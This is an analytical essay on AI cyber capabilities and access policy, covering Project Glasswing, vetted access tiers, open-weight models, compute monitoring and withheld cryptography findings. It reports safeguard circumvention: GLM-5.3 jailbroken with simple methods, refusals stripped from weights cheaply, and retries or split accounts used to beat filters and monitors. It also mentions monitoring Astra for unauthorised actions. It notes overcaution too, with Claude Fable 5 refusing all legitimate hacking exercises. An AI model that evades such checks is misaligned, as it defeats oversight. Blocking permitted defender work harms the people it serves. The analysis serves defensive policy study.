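| Breaking into actively defended networks | Often defenders | They control the machines, and each retry risks detection | Weak: a few short simulations with older models |
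| Investigating alerts | Attackers gain more on comparable tasks | Investigators rarely learn that they are wrong | Weak: one contest with 31 questions |
| Writing patches for known flaws | Unclear | Tests catch many bad patches but not all | Mixed: benchmarks disagree |
| Installing patches | Attackers | Compute speeds up exploits more than approvals and updates | Moderate: clear delays, but mostly older data |
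| Attacking AI models | Attackers | Trained attackers outpace longer reasoning, and new abilities open new attacks | Moderate: several tests, some with unusually generous access |
| Influence operations | Neither side gains much | Audiences cost far more than inference | Weak: no direct test of larger inference budgets |
| Payment fraud without the customer's consent | Defenders, but more from data than from longer reasoning | Payment networks see patterns that criminals cannot | Moderate: one large randomised trial, reported by the company |
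| Scams in which the victim pays | Attackers | AI replaces the scammer's labour, while banks can't see the lie | Weak: small experiments and rising losses with several possible causes |

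## Who should get access to models and compute

A developer or a government can separately provide a model, permission to use its hacking abilities, a large token budget, and money to pay for that budget. Anyone can buy GPT-6 Astra, for example, but OpenAI reserves the model's most advanced security abilities for vetted users, and a hospital that gets permission may still lack the money or staff to use them. Developers control the model and the permission. Access to a large token budget depends mostly on price, and most attackers can afford the $168 it cost to take over a simulated network.

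Every access policy also assumes something about the offence-defence balance. Giving selected defenders a model early helps only if they can use the head start to fix most of the flaws that attackers would later find. Open release assumes that defenders will gain at least as much from the model as attackers will.

### How long the head start lasted

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is the main test of giving defenders a head start. About 50 organisations that maintain important software got access to Mythos Preview, while the public did not. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in June, in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. That is a good reason to give them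 access first, because each fix protects far more people than the partner employs.

At that point, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The first signs of catching up came sooner, 107 days after Glasswing began. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) quotes a 23 July assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step company network, in one of ten attempts.

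Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, a February model. By that measure, it was about five months behind. This fits AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came closer. Z.ai released the model's weights at the end of August, about 143 days after Glasswing began. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a public benchmark, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that an open rival is dangerous. But CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and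 put it about four months behind the best American models.

The first partners therefore had a lead of 143 days, and those admitted in June had 87. In the cost model, a defender needs 180 days to complete all 18 fixes, which would raise the attacker's expected cost to $33,400. A lead of 143 days raises it to only about $14,300, and a lead of 87 days to about $8,300. The June group included the utilities and health organisations, which often take longest to update their systems.

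A developer can renew the head start with each new model, as Anthropic is now doing by giving vetted users Mythos 5.1. But each new model also finds new flaws, which defenders have to fix within another few months.

### Who fixed what

Organisations that own their code seem to have used the time best. Todd writes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that some Glasswing partners, responding to a survey, reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Fewer than half disclosed how many they had patched, so the survey is better evidence that they found vulnerabilities than that they fixed them.

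Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that business customers outside the programme patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Control of the code evidently mattered more for these customers than early access to the best model.

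Open-source projects have been much slower. The counts below come from Anthropic's May update, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Flaws counted | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
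| 22 May (high and critical only) | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| June | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |
| 30 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The last two rows cover almost the same number of flaws, so the jump in fixes probably reflects different record-keeping. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar mismatch in September, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes and its public ledger showed 202. If the dashboard and the latest count measure the same thing, maintainers completed about 208 fixes in twelve weeks. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 would take nearly five years.

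Schneier had already complained after the May update that almost none of the flaws had a patch. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Part of the backlog is less urgent than it looks, though. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Still, Anthropic (2026) conceded when it launched a new security programme in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced risk enough.

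The patching bottleneck weakens the case for giving many more people the means to search open-source code, because additional searchers increasingly find known flaws that haven't been fixed. Between September and November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to about 1,650, more than a fifth of all entries. Anthropic updates the ledger in batches, and some duplicates may come from its own repeated searches, so the count doesn't measure how often rivals find the same flaw. But the bottleneck is no reason to refuse access to a company that searches its own private code, because those searches add nothing to the workload of volunteer maintainers.

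Rediscovery also makes it riskier to leave flaws in the queue. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising. From January 2027, the company will therefore normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45. The shorter deadline gives maintainers a stronger reason to hurry, but could leave more users exposed to a public flaw with no patch. Anthropic plans to make exceptions for software that is hard to update and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

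### Vetting the users

In October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verifying security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models block most security work, while vetted users get fewer restrictions in one of three tiers. Todd gives the entry requirements and the results of a test in which models attempted simulated attacks with many stages:

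| Access | Who qualifies | Time to review an application | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | None | All, at the first prompt |
| Defense | Infrastructure operators of any size, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reported flaws | A few days | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks | A few weeks | 0 of 50 |
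| Specialized | Verified organisations that test power grids, flight systems, telecoms or bank transfers | Not stated; the US government takes part | Fewest restrictions of all |

With Red Team access, the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks, the same number as with no safeguards. For this kind of work, Anthropic therefore relies on vetting users instead of screening their requests, although it still blocks actions such as deploying ransomware.

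Defense access still relies on blocking, but blocking 92% of attacks would not stop someone who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would get past the filter is 57% (1 − 0.92^10). Anthropic therefore also needs to notice the blocked attempts. It requires enrolled organisations to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as closer surveillance in return for models without their filters. Some defenders will hesitate to leave records of their unpatched flaws with another company, because a breach there would expose those flaws.

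OpenAI combines a general release with a vetted tier. It released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September 2026, but at first limited the model's advanced security abilities to a small group of testers. It then planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers also check for misuse, so the remaining 8.5% would not all have succeeded.

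A general release with safeguards relies on the developer being able to tell attack from defence. Often it can't, because defenders need to write exploits too. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work that has little to do with security. Neither that post nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives a rate for these mistakes, so it is hard to weigh the disruption to defenders against the attacks prevented. Kassianik and colleagues' tests suggest that the disruption can be severe, since Claude Fable 5 refused all their hacking exercises.

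### How access leaks

The strongest objection to restricting a model is that attackers get the same abilities anyway, while defenders who follow the rules don't. Attackers can wait for a comparable open-weight model, buy access from someone who has it, or steal a vetted user's account.

Once an open-weight model catches up with the frontier, its safeguards hardly matter. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks. GLM-5.3 has safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple methods that all failed against Claude. One team removed the refusals from the model's parameters for about $4,400, though it had never tried this before, and other developers published altered versions within days of the model's release.

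For some attacks, criminals don't need a model as strong as the best one. A researcher at Anthropic gave a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the public details of a fix to the Chrome browser, and it turned them into a working exploit. Crosley reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of the model's time and $20.40. This was a single case, so the price is only a rough guide, but it shows why restricting the strongest models does little to protect organisations that take weeks to install patches.

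The NCSC's November warning described attackers who used illegally resold access to commercial models, but there is no good public estimate of how much access they bought. A reseller can open accounts under false names or use stolen ones, then pass on customers' requests. The developer still runs every request, which it doesn't do for a downloaded model, so it can detect the attack, close the account and sometimes warn the victim. If the developer monitors requests, resale therefore makes access restrictions less ineffective than an equally capable open-weight model does.

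Resale from a vetted account would be worse, because the buyer would get the model with many of its safeguards off. The risk also grows with the number of users. If each vetted organisation has a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one of 200 loses control is 87% (1 − 0.99^200). Among 100,000 organisations, about 1,000 would lose control of an account every year. Anyone running a scheme that admits everyone who needs access must therefore expect leaks and rely on catching misuse quickly.

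Restricting access can still help, since it needs to last only until defenders have fixed the most dangerous flaws. A few months of restriction probably helped companies that could patch their own products. It helped open-source projects much less, where most of the reported flaws were still unfixed when GLM-5.3 came out.

### The case for open release

An open-weight model also solves problems for defenders. A hospital can run it without sending private code or patient records to another company, a security researcher can use it without asking permission, and no developer can cut either of them off. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers.

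According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found no serious attacks publicly attributed to the model more than a month after Z.ai released its weights. Lambert takes this as a reason not to ban open models. It is weak evidence of safety because a month is a short time and victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. The NCSC later mentioned cheap open models in a warning, but that doesn't show how much GLM-5.3 in particular contributed.

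Open release looks best for widely shared software whose maintainers can fix flaws quickly, and worst for neglected systems that nobody will patch. A developer can't limit an openly released model to use on well-maintained software, or withdraw it if attackers turn out to gain more than defenders. Because restrictions can be loosened at any time, there is a reason to wait before releasing an unusually capable model, but only if defenders use the delay.

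### Money for tokens and money for repairs

A hospital or the owner of a small project may have permission to use a model but no budget for it. A subsidy is most useful where many people benefit but nobody has enough reason to pay alone, as with a software library that thousands of companies use and one volunteer maintains.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October, regularly scans important open-source projects for free. Eligible maintainers can also get a six-month Claude Ultra subscription. The scanner sends its findings straight to the maintainers because Anthropic's reviewers could not keep up. By October, the reviewers had checked about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate findings (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

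This moves the work to people with even less time. The curl project received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 by early November. Its maintainer found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low-severity, and had not yet decided on the other nine. Of the 25 decided reports, 76% were wrong, although Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are real. Unreviewed findings contain more errors, especially in a project as heavily audited as curl.

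Free tokens can therefore leave a project worse off unless someone also pays for repairs. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Suppose a finding costs $300 in tokens, and checking and fixing it takes $1,000 of an expert's time. The full credits would pay for over 330,000 findings, and the donations for 4,000 fixes. The real imbalance is smaller because most Glasswing partners employ their own engineers, but volunteers don't have engineers on staff to make the fixes.

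Hospitals and water companies, by contrast, mostly run software that other companies wrote, so finding flaws in it doesn't let them repair it. They need people to install updates, isolate old machines and watch for intruders. Anthropic's programme for critical infrastructure therefore sends engineers to work on site as well as supplying models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter from August in which more than 100 companies warned that hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

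### Checks on very large budgets

A provider could also let anyone use a model but apply identity checks or closer monitoring to customers who buy a very large amount of compute. No developer appears to have published results from such a scheme, so the case for it depends on how much attacks and ordinary work cost.

Checking how many tokens each task uses would not work well, because attacks and legitimate work use overlapping amounts. GPT-6.2 Astra used about 73 million tokens in its median takeover of Zero Energy, while software work that would take a person a week can take an agent billions of tokens. Any limit low enough to catch the takeover would therefore also catch a lot of legitimate programming.

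Suppose 100,000 tasks a day exceed the limit, and ten of them are attacks. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the honest tasks would raise about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than 1% would be real. If each alert took 15 minutes to review, the provider would need about 250 hours of staff time a day. An attacker could also spread the work over several accounts, which takes almost no extra effort when the attempts don't depend on one another.

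A limit might work better against large campaigns. At Astra's median cost, a thousand takeovers would cost $168,000 and use 73 billion tokens, enough to justify asking a new customer who they are and what they are doing. The check would make a campaign riskier and more expensive for a criminal, while most customers who spend that much already have a contract and a known address. It would not affect attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines.

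A model's actions are a better guide than the number of tokens it uses. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's external work that involves tools, mainly to catch the model taking unauthorised actions, and says this takes significant compute. Monitoring everything avoids having to choose a limit, but it still produces false alarms and gives the provider a detailed view of its customers' work.

### A weakness with no quick patch

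On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

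The case for secrecy is stronger here than for most software flaws. A maintainer can fix a bug in one place and send out an update, but a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics affects every system that uses it. The remedy is to move those systems to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. Publishing the methods now would help attackers immediately, while most defenders would need months or years to respond.

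Anthropic made the opposite choice in July and published improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. It said that neither attack affected systems in use. The two decisions are consistent if the test is whether publication would endanger working systems before their owners could replace the cryptography.

Partial disclosure also caused problems. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat", but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a week of increasingly dire speculation that common encryption had failed completely. Some of the confusion arose because Anthropic had also published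 unrelated papers about weaknesses in post-quantum methods. Organisations still don't know which of their systems are most exposed, though the remedy is the same whichever algorithm is affected.

The two discoveries are also evidence that rivals with similar models can reach similar results within a short time. The strength of this evidence depends on details that the companies have kept secret, including whether they found the same weakness and how much time passed between the discoveries. Both are American laboratories that may use similar methods, so a third group might take longer. But other groups can now learn from the announcement that there is a weakness to find and that the newer standards are the wrong place to look.

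The companies drew a similar lesson and opposed limits on their own research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If she is right, secrecy can also protect people only for a limited time. Open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months on hacking tests, and the companies' own move could take until nearly seven months after the announcement. Open-weight models may be further behind in mathematics, and further still behind the laboratories' unreleased models, so the comparison is only a reason to avoid delay.

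### Who decides, and who has to wait

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) warns that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. One of the agencies involved, the NSA, both protects American systems and intercepts foreign communications, so it could benefit if other countries moved to the new standards slowly. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used these weaknesses, but outsiders can't check.

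Restricted models raise the same concern on a larger scale. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most about one in a thousand of those who would need the tools. Most of the rest had no say in who got access first, and had to rely on weaker public models and on partners fixing the software they used.

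The US government plays a large part in these decisions. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, just as GLM-5.2 appeared. American officials also help review applicants for Anthropic's highest access tier. An electric utility outside the US that wants that access to test its own grid may therefore need US government approval, which could be hard to get during a trade dispute.

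Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells a tool for finding and fixing flaws and decides which other security firms get its least restricted models. This doesn't show that it has chosen unfairly, and the October tiers are open to small hospitals and individual researchers who would not have qualified for Glasswing. Open release also leaves the decision about access to a private company, since Z.ai decided for everyone when it published GLM-5.3.

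Developers could reduce the danger without giving everyone unrestricted access. They could publish how many applicants they accept and reject in each country, let an outside body hear appeals, and report how often their safeguards block legitimate work. If they withhold a discovery, they could show the evidence to independent experts in several countries and set a date for publication. Each extra person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely, so outside review would be riskier for a weakness in cryptography than for a list of rejected applicants, which contains nothing an attacker could use.
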